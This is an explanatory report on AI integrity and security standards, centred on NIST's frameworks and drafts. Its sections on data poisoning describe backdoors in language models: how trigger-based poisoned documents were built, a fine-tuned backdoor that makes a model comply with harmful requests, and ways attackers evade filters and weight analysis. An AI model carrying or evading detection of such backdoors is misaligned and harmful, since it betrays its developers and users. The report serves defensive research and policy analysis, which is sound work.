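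General software standards cover part of the problem. SLSA, an industry specification now at version 1.2, sets levels of protection for source code and for the process that builds software from it. Tan and colleagues argue that it largely leaves out where training data came from and how models change. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, helps buyers check whether they use a component found to be compromised. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. The list makes a compromised model easier to trace, but only after someone has discovered the compromise.

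### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or double that amount.

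The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

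The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but did not work with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German. The other, which they added during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

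This is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, at least for simple backdoors in models of these sizes, but much weaker evidence about attacks on frontier models. Producing gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to a spy, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

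Later experiments had mixed results on whether backdoors survive clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining survived a full course of it in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. However, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, hundreds of times its share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, and one of the two ways of writing the poisoned documents worked much less well. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor that had been introduced during fine-tuning. Post-training may or may not remove a backdoor, so developers should not rely on it.

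### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to estimate how well a data filter would have to work. If the filter catches a share *r* of poisoned documents and *k* must reach the model, the attacker has to plant *k*/(1 − *r*) documents. With *k* = 250 and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent, the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents, or about 287 million tokens at 1,150 tokens per document.

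They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029 per cent of the total. If the filter caught only 99 per cent, 29 million tokens would be enough. Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million, or 0.00042 per cent of the total.

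The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. Their own models differed in size by a factor of only about 22. The estimate also assumes that the developer collects every planted document and that post-training doesn't remove the backdoor. If either of these last two assumptions is wrong, the attacker needs more documents or may fail altogether.

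Another assumption is that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. This could be wrong in either direction. A quarter of a million documents with the same trigger would stand out, and a developer who found a few could search for the rest. But an attacker who understood the filter could write documents that nearly always pass, and might then need only a few hundred. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

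Finally, the estimate assumes that the filter never removes clean text. If it removed 0.1 per cent of it, the developer would lose 100 billion clean tokens, about 350 times the amount of poison. Only about 3 in every 1,000 removed tokens would be poisoned, so reviewing the removed text by hand would be a very slow way to find an attack. A stricter filter would catch more poison but also remove more useful text, which could make the model less capable.

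The calculation is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a filter can still help. One that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents forces an attacker to plant a thousand times as many, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but probably not for a state.

If poisoned data gets into training, the developer can still examine the finished model for backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing the model's answers is unlikely to reveal one. Analysing the weights and internal activity can reveal backdoors that such tests miss, but attackers can design backdoors to evade that analysis too.

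### Security levels and the proposal to NIST

Banerjee and Aarne base their proposed standards on five security levels for protecting models against theft, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand, and level 1 protects only against amateurs. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add integrity protections at levels 3 to 5, in the same standards that cover confidentiality, so that companies don't have to follow competing documents.

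| Level | Attackers | Assumed team | Assumed budget | Proposed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | First |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million | Second, after more research |
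| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people over several years | Close to $1 billion | Last, when the technology is mature |

The standards would cover development and deployment, from data provenance and insider threats to checks on the weights a company serves. A separate standard for the highest level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to frontier AI in 43 controls. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead, and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029.

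The levels suit weight theft better than data poisoning. They sensibly rank attackers by the resources they can use to break in, because a thief has to get at the weights, but someone can poison the public web without breaking in. A developer could run an SL5 data centre and still train on a poisoned page that its own software collected. An integrity standard would therefore need separate requirements for training data. For now, these could require the developer to keep records and run filters, but nobody could set a credible pass mark for data being free of poison.

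NIST's standards would be voluntary and would not require an audit. Banerjee and Aarne separately recommend that the US government pay expert teams to attack AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and participation could become compulsory for some federal contractors by the third year. These exercises would produce much better evidence than a policy review, but the detailed results would be classified, so ordinary customers would learn little about any particular company. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining attacks, because a realistic test would have to follow the poison through the whole development process.

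### Cost and readiness

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their safeguards impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. They do not estimate the total, and the burden probably varies a great deal between safeguards. Hashing, signing and a second approval add little work because releases are rare compared with training steps. Saving every training step would be far more burdensome. Dividing the filter work among isolated teams slows researchers down, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

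Banerjee and Aarne consider all these defences underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for the necessary research without government help. Their caution is justified, but it applies much more to detecting poisoning than to protecting files. A developer has little excuse for releasing unsigned weights or letting one employee replace a production model. Even a developer that avoids both mistakes may be unable to show that its training data was clean. Banerjee and Aarne's fourth approach, AI control, therefore uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm a deployed model could do if it were compromised.

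## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write standards that protect models against tampering. The agency's best-known publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is far broader and much less specific than such standards. It is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the harm AI systems may do, whether through attacks, errors, unfair decisions or leaks of personal data. An organisation that follows it should end up with good records of its risks and how it handled them. But the organisation decides how much risk to accept, so following the framework is weak evidence that a system is safe. Texas law nevertheless gives organisations credit for following the framework.

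### Origins and revision

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that promotes technical standards but is not a regulator, according to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NIST for a framework to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI manage its risks. Many standards for software risk already existed, but NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the risks of AI as unique in many ways.

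NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre.

The White House asked for changes sooner, telling NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. This affects only a few of the outcomes listed in version 1.0. One gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, another calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context, and a third covers the environmental impact of training models. None mentions misinformation or climate change by name.

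On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence, which is now the heading for AI on NIST's website. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the current edition until NIST completes the new one.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

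NIST describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics. The first is that the system is valid and reliable, so it does its intended job and keeps doing it under the expected conditions. NIST treats this as the base for the other six. The system should also be safe, so that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps.

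Three more characteristics concern information about the system and about individuals. If a system is accountable and transparent, people can learn what happened and who is responsible for it. If it is explainable and interpretable, they can learn how it reached a result and what the result means. A privacy-enhanced system limits what it reveals or infers about individuals.

Finally, the system should be fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST points out that bias can enter through institutions, unrepresentative data or the way people interpret a system's output, even when nobody intends to discriminate. It also warns that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair, because people with disabilities, for instance, may still be unable to use it.

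The characteristics can conflict. When data is scarce, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate, which can make it less fair to small groups. NIST says that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

Integrity, meaning freedom from tampering, is a small part of the framework. It falls under security and resilience, where NIST mentions data poisoning and model theft. Only one of the framework's 72 detailed outcomes mentions security by name. An organisation could therefore implement most of the framework well and learn very little about whether anyone had altered its model.

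### The four functions

NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions, each with categories and subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training, including for AI from suppliers | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, setting, limits and likely effects | 5 | 18 |
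| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and prepares for failures | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

NIST's 72 subcategories are outcomes to aim for, such as "Fairness and bias [...] are evaluated and results are documented", not requirements. NIST says that they are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them according to their resources.

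Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to set up governance first, then map a system's risks, and then measure or manage them. They should return to earlier steps as the system or its use changes.

### A worked example: a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads a triage nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs and flags patients who need a doctor urgently. A staff member worries that the model will miss more urgent cases among patients who need an interpreter, because nurses tend to write shorter notes about them. NIST leaves the form of the paperwork largely open, but a careful hospital could deal with this risk as follows.

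Under Govern, the hospital prepares documents that apply to all its AI systems. It keeps an inventory of the systems (Govern 1.6) and a register of relevant laws, including those against discrimination (Govern 1.1). A chart of responsibilities shows who may approve or suspend a model (Govern 2.1). A policy signed by senior executives makes them responsible for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3).

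The hospital first records its concern about interpreters in the Map function. A context statement describes the model's purpose, its users and the patients it will affect (Map 1.1). An impact assessment estimates how often the model might miss an urgent case and what would happen to the patient (Map 5.1). The hospital also writes a risk-tolerance statement (Map 1.5) that allows the model to miss at most 8 per cent of urgent cases in any group of patients, a limit the hospital chooses itself.

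Under Measure, the hospital writes a test plan that divides the results by group (Measure 1.1) and then a bias report (Measure 2.11). It runs the model on the records of 2,000 past patients who turned out to be urgent cases, 100 of whom had needed an interpreter. The model misses 12 per cent of those 100 patients and 5 per cent of the other 1,900. The overall miss rate of 5.4 per cent looks acceptable but hides the difference between the two groups.

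With 100 patients in the smaller group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's miss rate in that group runs from about 7 to 20 per cent. The hospital can be fairly sure that the model does worse for these patients, but not that it exceeds the 8 per cent limit. A good tolerance statement would have specified in advance whether the hospital must show that the model meets the limit, or whether it is enough that the tests do not show the model exceeding it. NIST does not specify which. Clinicians who did not build the model then review the findings and write a memo (Measure 1.3).

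Manage begins with a recorded decision on whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1). The hospital decides to use the model only for patients who do not need an interpreter, and records the reason in its risk treatment plan (Manage 1.3). It could instead have flagged the other patients at a lower score, which would have caught more urgent cases but raised more false alarms and lengthened the wait for everyone else. The hospital also notifies staff of the remaining risks (Manage 1.4), writes a shutdown procedure that identifies who can switch the model off (Manage 2.4), and adopts a monitoring plan to compare the groups every month (Manage 4.1).

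An outside assessor could check that these documents agree with one another, repeat the test and see whether the hospital kept to its own limit. If a patient later came to harm, the records would also show what the hospital knew and who made the decision.

A second hospital could set its limit at 15 per cent, get the same test results, use the model for everyone and produce an equally complete set of documents. An assessor might think 15 per cent is far too high, but nothing in NIST's framework forbids it.

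### What the profiles add

Profiles make the framework more specific. An organisation can write its own by describing its current practice and its target, then planning how to close the gap. NIST also writes profiles for technologies and sectors.

NIST published its profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, in July 2024. It adds suggested actions for 12 risks. The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the risks, which range from help with chemical or biological weapons to confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. The list gives organisations a useful starting point for Map because it includes risks they might otherwise miss. A hospital that bought a chatbot, for example, might not think of copyright claims or faults in a supplier's components.

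One of the profile's 12 risks, confusingly named "information integrity", concerns false and misleading content, not tampering with models. Tampering falls mainly under information security or the risks of using other companies' components. The list also includes environmental impacts, so the White House's instruction on misinformation and climate change applies more directly to the profile than to the framework's core.

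A planned profile for critical infrastructure could be more demanding. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out NIST's plans for it. The profile is meant to help operators of essential services choose practices for managing AI risk, and then state their requirements clearly to developers and suppliers. It would deal with old equipment, widely scattered sites and the need for systems that fail safely, and would put more emphasis on resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life.

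Some of their examples suggest requirements that an assessor could test. They mention robots and vehicles with deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always respond to a given condition in the same way. Similarly, in a water plant where a model recommends pump settings, a simple controller could reject any setting outside a fixed range. As with the limited permissions in ETSI's standard, an assessor could test the controller without understanding the model.

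Other examples are much harder to assess. Sheh and Stanley include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified guardrails". Such an agent must handle attacks that nobody anticipated, so tests before deployment can cover only a small part of what it may face. The concept note contains no requirements yet. On the accompanying web page, *Concept Note*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will advise on the profile.

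### Should NIST set a pass mark?

The framework supports assurance mainly by providing a shared vocabulary and a list of things to document. If a hospital and its supplier both use "risk tolerance" and "residual risk" in NIST's sense, they can at least tell whether they disagree. NIST sets no pass mark, names no assessor and issues no certificate. It recommends that people other than the front-line developers take part in regular assessments, but they may work for the same organisation. The resulting documents have no expiry date, although NIST wants organisations to keep repeating the work.

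NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using an AI system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. This is the closest NIST comes to setting a limit on risk, but each organisation judges whether its own system's risks are unacceptable.

There are good reasons for this restraint. In 2023, NIST saw no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks and warned that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. A bad pass mark could be worse than none if developers tuned their systems to it and buyers stopped asking questions. Acceptable risk also depends heavily on use. An error rate that is harmless in a system that recommends films could kill people in an emergency department, so no single limit would suit both. A detailed standard from January 2023 would also have predated many of the uses that NIST now has to consider, such as the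 security agents in its infrastructure plans.

But the organisation that sets the risk tolerance is often not the one that bears the risk. The second hospital gets faster triage, while patients who need interpreters get longer and more dangerous waits. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give organisations the right incentives. The framework relies on commitment from senior managers, and those who most need a limit may be the least likely to set a strict one.

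*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, also objects that developers of the most capable models write their own safety rules with little oversight, whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories that each carry required safeguards. The proposal would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies create a comparable scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

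The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, but no test shows with similar precision how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A hazard scale would therefore have the same measurement problem that made NIST cautious. It also would not protect the triage patients, because a biased hospital model poses none of the three dangers on the scale.

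Still, the difficulty of measurement is a much stronger argument against one universal pass mark than against all outside limits. The hospital in the example could measure its miss rate well enough, but no outside authority had set a maximum. A health regulator could set one, or at least require hospitals to publish their own before they test. NIST's framework leaves room for this, because NIST tells organisations to follow any limits that the law or their sector has already established. The framework's flexibility is most worrying where no such limits exist.

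### Use in laws and contracts

Legislators have treated following the framework as a sign that a company took reasonable care. Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, covers anyone who does business in the state, makes products or services that its residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Its main provisions have an effective date of 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a person is not liable under the law if they substantially comply with NIST's framework or a similar recognised standard.

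This protection could save a company a lot of money. Greenberg Traurig put the penalties at $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company can cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it cannot, with up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations. The law thus supplies some of the incentive that NIST's framework lacks. However, the defence may also depend on how the company discovered the violation, so it may not provide blanket immunity.

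It is also unclear what it means to comply substantially with a document that contains no requirements. A company that had achieved 60 of the 72 subcategories might have skipped the one relevant to the violation, such as the evaluation of bias. A court could reasonably ask whether the company had dealt with the risk that led to the violation. Records like the hospital's would then be valuable evidence, and a general policy that mentions NIST should count for much less.

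Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, annual impact assessments and a risk-management programme. Before it took effect, the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

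Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the assessments, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. GLACIS, a company that tracks state AI laws, confirms that following NIST's framework is therefore no longer a legal defence in the state. Companies there may still find the framework useful for organising their work, but older guides that advertise the defence are out of date.

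Buyers can also write the framework into contracts, but the benefit depends on the wording. If the hospital's contract only requires the supplier to "align with the NIST AI RMF", the supplier could comply with a policy document and a few meetings. NIST doesn't set a pass mark or specify who should assess the system, so a stronger clause would set a maximum miss rate and could let the hospital appoint its own tester. It would also name the subcategories that matter and require the supplier to provide test results for each group of patients and repeat the tests after every model update.

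Figures on how many organisations use the framework need similar care. NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, so a company that has adopted five and one that has adopted all 72 can both truthfully tell a survey that they use it. To find out how fully they apply it, a researcher would have to ask about individual subcategories and check the documents behind the answers, as an assessor does when scoring a company with a maturity model. Even full adoption would not show that the framework makes AI systems safer. In version 1.0, NIST left that question to future evaluations and encouraged users to check whether their risk management had improved.

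## NIST's security controls for AI systems

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's cybersecurity publications are much more definite, with a catalogue of about a thousand safeguards, instructions for checking them and, for federal agencies, a procedure that ends with a named official deciding whether a system may operate. NIST is adapting these publications to AI, but most of that work was still in draft in December 2026. The drafts mainly explain how to apply existing safeguards to models and training data, and add almost no new requirements so far.

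### How the documents fit together

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) lists 106 outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One outcome is that the organisation makes, protects and tests backups of its data. Any organisation can use the framework, and each decides how to reach the outcomes.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, is more specific. Its control on backups, CP-09, requires an organisation to copy its data and system documentation at intervals it chooses and to protect the copies. Many controls leave details like this to the organisation, and NIST calls them organisation-defined parameters. NIST also publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for most of their systems. Other organisations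 can usually choose whether to use it, although many defence contractors have to meet SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from it.

A profile selects and ranks the framework's outcomes for one sector or technology, while an overlay adapts the catalogue's controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, NIST's draft profile for AI advises organisations to keep validated versions of their models and clean copies of their training data as backups, and an overlay could set how often to back them up.

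### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI changes about each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published this preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, in December 2025. It has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI.

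Each outcome has a priority rating from 1 to 3 for each focus area. Outcomes rated 1 are high priority, and organisations should usually address them first. Those rated 2 are moderate priority, and those rated 3 are "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low priority. They describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

The ratings and advice for outcome PR.PS-01, on configuration management, show how the profile works:

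| Focus area | Rating | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Track and manage the AI system's settings, because its performance depends closely on them |
| Defend | 1 | Keep versions of model configurations, prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules |
| Thwart | 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag suspicious logins. If an engineer raises the score at which the model sends an alert, fewer attacks will trigger one, so the bank should record who changed the setting and its previous value. The bank should keep such records whether or not its attackers use AI, which may explain the 3 under Thwart. The profile also lists the matching controls in SP 800-53, here CM-01 to CM-11, so the bank can look up what to do.

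The profile is less convincing on poisoned data. Megas and colleagues discuss poisoning under the protection of stored data (PR.DS-01), which has a rating of 1 under both Secure and Defend, but they conclude that it needs the same protective measures as other software, namely encryption and backups. Those measures protect a stored dataset from later changes but don't address poisoned data it already contains.

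### What readers criticised

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments there and during the public comment period. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, IR 8607) summarises the workshop, whose themes included governance problems, the stability of the profile over time, and the need for consistent terms and specific, risk-based guidance.

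Participants generally supported the profile, but they wanted more on AI agents, which act with little supervision. NIST reports that they asked for use cases and worked examples, but also for guidelines that were not too specific, because detailed ones would soon be outdated. Testing AI systems was a common difficulty, and participants discussed how performance metrics, benchmarks and certification might help.

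Many readers found the ratings unclear, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session in April. They asked how NIST had chosen the ratings and what it meant for one outcome to have different ratings in different focus areas. The entry on backups (PR.DS-11), for example, gives identical advice under Secure and Defend, but the rating is 2 under Secure and 3 under Defend.

NIST prefers to drop the ratings. It argues that priorities differ between sectors, may conflict with those in other profiles, and would soon become outdated. These are good reasons, but without the ratings a small company would have 106 outcomes and much less guidance on where to start.

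Readers also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", because organisations differ in what they consider standard and the phrase can hide risks specific to AI. NIST would prefer "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is clearer, but NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still implies that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI. That doesn't follow, because NIST may have missed something. NIST also considered a definition without this claim, which would have been safer.

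Commenters disagreed about bills of materials for AI systems. Some wanted them for audits, while others thought the standards and tools too immature. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session favours a minimum list of contents, including the sources of training data, the system prompt and signatures for model files. It also suggests data, such as a hash of the weights, that an auditor could use to confirm which model is running. This would partly provide the attestation that Banerjee and Aarne want.

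### Control overlays for AI

NIST is preparing overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It is starting with predictive AI, which covers models that classify things or forecast outcomes, such as credit-scoring models. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of that overlay in January. For the agent overlays, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security and received over 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

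The outline covers two uses of predictive AI. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a model uses job applicants' résumés to predict who would succeed, and does the first round of screening. To write the overlay, NIST matches known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and then adapts controls to the two uses. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline.

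The outline contains 11 adapted controls as examples, five of them from the moderate baseline. In ten of them, NIST proposes to change only the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control. In the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also fills in a blank but does not change the wording of the requirements.

This limits what an assessor can enforce. Organisations use the discussion in SP 800-53 as they see fit, so an assessor who judges a system by the control's wording could not fail it for ignoring the new advice about AI. An agency can solve this by writing the advice into its own security plan as a commitment. NIST could solve it for everyone by putting the most important points into the requirements, which the outline's format allows.

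The outline names 48 more controls that NIST may include. Two of them, SI-07 (software and information integrity) and SR-04 (provenance), are the most directly relevant to tampering with models and data, but NIST has not yet published AI guidance for either.

### A worked example: least privilege for a résumé model

Least privilege, control AC-06, is one of the 11 examples. The original one-sentence control requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the authorised access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It doesn't mention models or training data.

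NIST's new discussion extends the idea to AI. Organisations should consider giving training pipelines, the services that run the model, and monitoring agents separate identities. They should restrict each account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects the necessary permissions to change over the system's life, so organisations would have to review them. NIST also links the control to attacks that poison data or models.

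Suppose a federal agency trains a résumé model on past applications. It could set up three accounts:

| Account | Access it needs | Forbidden action for an assessor to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Read the approved applications; save new models to a test area | Overwrite the live model's weights |
| Screening service | Read the live weights and new applications | Change the weights or open the training data |
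| Monitoring agent | Read logs and scores | Delete a log or change a score |

SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing controls, uses three methods: examine, interview and test. An assessor could examine the list of accounts and compare each permission with the task it serves. The engineer who runs the training pipeline might say in an interview that the team still shares an old administrator password. The assessor could then log in as the screening service and try to overwrite a copy of the weights in a test environment that has the same permissions as the live one. If the system blocks and records the attempt, the control works for that account.

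This is strong evidence that a hacker who took over the screening service could not use its account to swap the model, but much weaker evidence that the model is protected from poisoned data. Anyone can apply for a job, and the agency updates the model using the results of interviews and hires. The training pipeline needs to read those records, so least privilege would not keep out misleading applications written to influence the model. The agency would need other safeguards, such as limiting how much one group of similar applications can affect an update.

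### Secure development of AI models

An agency that buys a model has little influence over how the developer trained it. NIST addresses developers in SP 800-218A (2024), which expands its general guide on secure software development to cover generative AI and powerful general-purpose models that people could misuse.

SP 800-218A advises developers to protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes. For the weights, it suggests measures such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures and approval by several people. It also advises developers to record where their data came from, if known, and to check the data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.

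This comes closer than the Cyber AI Profile to the integrity standards that Banerjee and Aarne propose, and NIST has already finished it. But it is general advice, without security levels or a pass mark. An assessor could confirm that a developer stores its weights securely and that no one person can release them. The assessor could confirm only that the developer looked for poisoning. NIST wants to map SP 800-53 controls to these practices, which would help assessors turn the advice into definite checks.

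### How a federal agency reaches a decision

Federal agencies use controls as part of NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is older than and separate from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An agency first prepares and rates the harm a security failure could do. It might rate the potential harm for the résumé model as moderate, because a breach could expose applicants' personal data and distort hiring. It then works through five more steps.

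1. **Select.** The agency starts with the moderate baseline and adapts it. Once NIST finishes the predictive AI overlay, the agency could apply it here.
2. **Implement.** Engineers set up the controls and describe them in a security plan.
3. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether each control works and reports any weaknesses.
4. **Authorise.** A senior official reads the plan, the assessment report and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
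5. **Monitor.** The agency keeps checking the controls, analyses changes to the system and reports to the official, who can withdraw the authorisation.

The fourth step makes this quite different from certification, because the official may approve a system that failed some of its checks. For instance, the agency may urgently need the system and plan to fix the faults within 90 days. An authorisation therefore means that an identifiable person accepted the risk on the agency's behalf, whether or not the system met every requirement.

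For moderate-impact systems, the assessor has to be independent of the people who run the system but can work for the same agency, as the authorizing official does. Job applicants, who would be harmed if someone tampered with the model, have no part in the authorization decision and normally never see the assessment report. Still, the procedure has an advantage over NIST's AI framework, because the official has to sign the decision and can later be asked to explain it.

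NIST's overlays will not automatically bind agencies. NIST has told organisations that they may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. An agency could make an overlay compulsory for its own systems, and the White House could make one compulsory across the government.

### When the vendor updates the model

Suppose the agency rents the résumé model from a vendor that replaces it every month. Over a three-year authorisation, the agency would use about 35 versions that did not exist when the official signed it.

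Two controls in the outline deal with this problem. CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it. In the new discussion, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to behaviour and the data pipeline. RA-05 requires vulnerability scans, which NIST proposes running when the system is deployed, after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals the organisation chooses according to risk.

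The two controls work poorly together. If a minor change can have major effects, the agency cannot tell from the vendor's description whether an update is significant enough to require a new scan. Vulnerability scanners are good at finding known flaws in software libraries, but they would not normally find a backdoor in new weights.

The agency also cannot analyse a change it doesn't know about, so it would need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available for, say, 30 days. The agency could then run 1,000 past applications through both versions. If 60 applicants got a different recommendation, staff could read those applications before switching and check whether the new version treated any group worse. The agency should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept. If the vendor refuses to give notice, the agency will have to repeat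 the test regularly and will discover changes only after they take effect.

A full reauthorisation every month would be very expensive and would probably become a formality. It would be better for the official to approve in advance the kinds of update that staff may accept, the tests they must run and the results that would send the decision back to the official. This would work well for ordinary faults and gradual changes in behaviour, but much less well against a deliberate backdoor.

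### What is final and what is still a draft

| Publication | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Security outcomes | Final |
| SP 800-53 and SP 800-53A | Controls and how to assess them | Final, with periodic updates |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Final |
| IR 8596 | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft |
| IR 8607 | Summary of the January workshop | Published; contains no requirements |
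| IR 8605 and 8605A | Overlay method; predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| IR 8605B, C and D | Generative AI; developers; agents | Planned |

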